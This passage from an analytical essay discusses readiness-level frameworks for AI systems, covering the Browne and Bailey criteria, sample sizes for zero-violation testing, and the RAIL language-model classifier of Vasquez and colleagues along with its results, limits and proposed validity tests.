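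The framework gives less guidance on where to set the minimum. Browne and Bailey would reject a system that invented information in 10 per cent of trials, but they leave decision-makers to set the acceptable rate for the mission. They admit that alignment is partly a value judgement, and suggest that a system might pass if extensive testing found no violation of certain rules. How much that proves depends on the number of tests. If a system breaks a rule with probability *p* in each independent test, the chance of seeing no violation in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. About 300 tests without a violation would rule out a violation rate above 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000. The result holds only for conditions like those in the tests.

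Commanders could also deploy a system that only partly met one standard if the need were urgent, provided they recorded the shortfall. This is in effect a waiver, but the record makes it more informative than a bare decision to proceed.

Browne and colleagues applied their framework to hypothetical AI systems and found that the systems often had serious gaps despite high ratings on the ordinary scale. Vasquez and colleagues report that a system at level 9 on the ordinary scale could score as low as 1 on the replacement. Hypothetical cases can show that the two scales measure different things, but not how many real military systems would fail. The experts' low opinion of the ordinary scale also doesn't show that the replacement works better.

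### An automatic classifier

Assessing five areas requires several kinds of expert, and human assessors often disagree. In August 2026, Vasquez and colleagues published RAIL, a classifier that assigns a level to an AI project based on a written description. Their nine-level scale combines the machine learning levels, the European ratings and an older set of data-related criteria. They call it the Unified AI Readiness Level, or AIRL. Browne and colleagues use the same abbreviation for a different scale, so "AIRL 4" is ambiguous unless the writer names the source.

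The classifier runs one language model in several separate roles. One role finds the most realistic setting in which the project has worked and proposes a level, *L*. Six others each look for one kind of problem: an unclear goal, missing data, poor data quality, doubtful legal rights to the data, missing expert knowledge or an unsuitable algorithm. Each sets a cap, *c*, of 9 if it finds no problem, or 6 or 4 if it does. An ordinary program then calculates

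level = min(*L*, *c*₁, …, *c*₆, *r*),

where *r* is 7 for a project in a regulated field without stated certification, and 9 otherwise. In a final role, the language model reviews the result and may lower it but not raise it.

Vasquez and colleagues tried this on ten master's and doctoral theses from one Mexican research centre and compared it with giving the same language model a whole scale in a single prompt.

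| Method | Most common level | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scale, single prompt | 4 | 4 to 6 |
| European AI version, single prompt | 7 | 4 to 7 |
| Unified scale, single prompt | 5 | 3 to 5 |
| Unified scale, RAIL | 5 | 3 to 5 |

The European version put six of the ten theses at level 7, which requires a prototype in real use. One of the six had tested its method on a single physical object. Vasquez and colleagues reasonably consider such ratings too high for student research. RAIL gave eight theses the same level as the single prompt did on the unified scale, and rated the other two one level lower. It found an acknowledgment in a thesis on detecting tomatoes that the validation data were unbalanced, and capped the project at level 4.

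The study has no accuracy figure, because no expert had rated the theses. The plausible results are weak evidence of accuracy, since theses seldom get beyond the middle of the scale. A program that rated every thesis 5 would have matched RAIL exactly on six of the ten and come within one level on nine. Vasquez and colleagues also used only one language model and one run. A different model had already summarised the experiments, so some evidence may have been lost before it reached the classifier.

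The nearest thing to an accuracy figure comes from an earlier system, which estimated ordinary readiness levels through a conversation with the user. Vasquez and colleagues report that it matched experts exactly on four of eight prototypes and came within one level on three more. These figures measure agreement with experts, who may be wrong.

RAIL can also give a project a higher level if its author leaves out its weaknesses. The six roles that look for problems may set a cap only when the author admits a weakness in the text, so that the language model can't penalise a project for a gap that has no basis in the text. The tomato thesis lost a level because its author admitted a weakness, and would probably have kept it if the author had left that sentence out. If a funder used the classifier to screen applications, applicants would soon learn to leave out such admissions.

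The minimum rule avoids arithmetic on ordinal levels, although Vasquez and colleagues then average the levels to compare the methods. RAIL also allows a technology's level to fall, because it rates a reworked system by its current state. But it rates a document rather than a running system, so it can't detect later drift.

### Testing the scales against outcomes

None of these proposals has passed a test of predictive validity. To run such a test, a company could rate each model at release and count how many it had to withdraw within six months. If it withdrew 10 per cent of the models that met every threshold and 30 per cent of those that missed at least one, about 60 models in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Because AI models have short lives, results would arrive within a year or two, whereas a study of spacecraft might take a decade.

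A company following the rules would not release models that missed a threshold, so it would never learn whether they would have failed. Urgent exceptions would supply some cases, but probably in harder conditions than usual. The background testing that Lavin and colleagues recommend at level 8 would supply better evidence. The company could run rejected models on live data without acting on their output, and see whether they made more errors than the accepted ones. It should also check whether the readiness level predicted those errors any better than the model's error rate in its last ordinary test, which costs much less to obtain.
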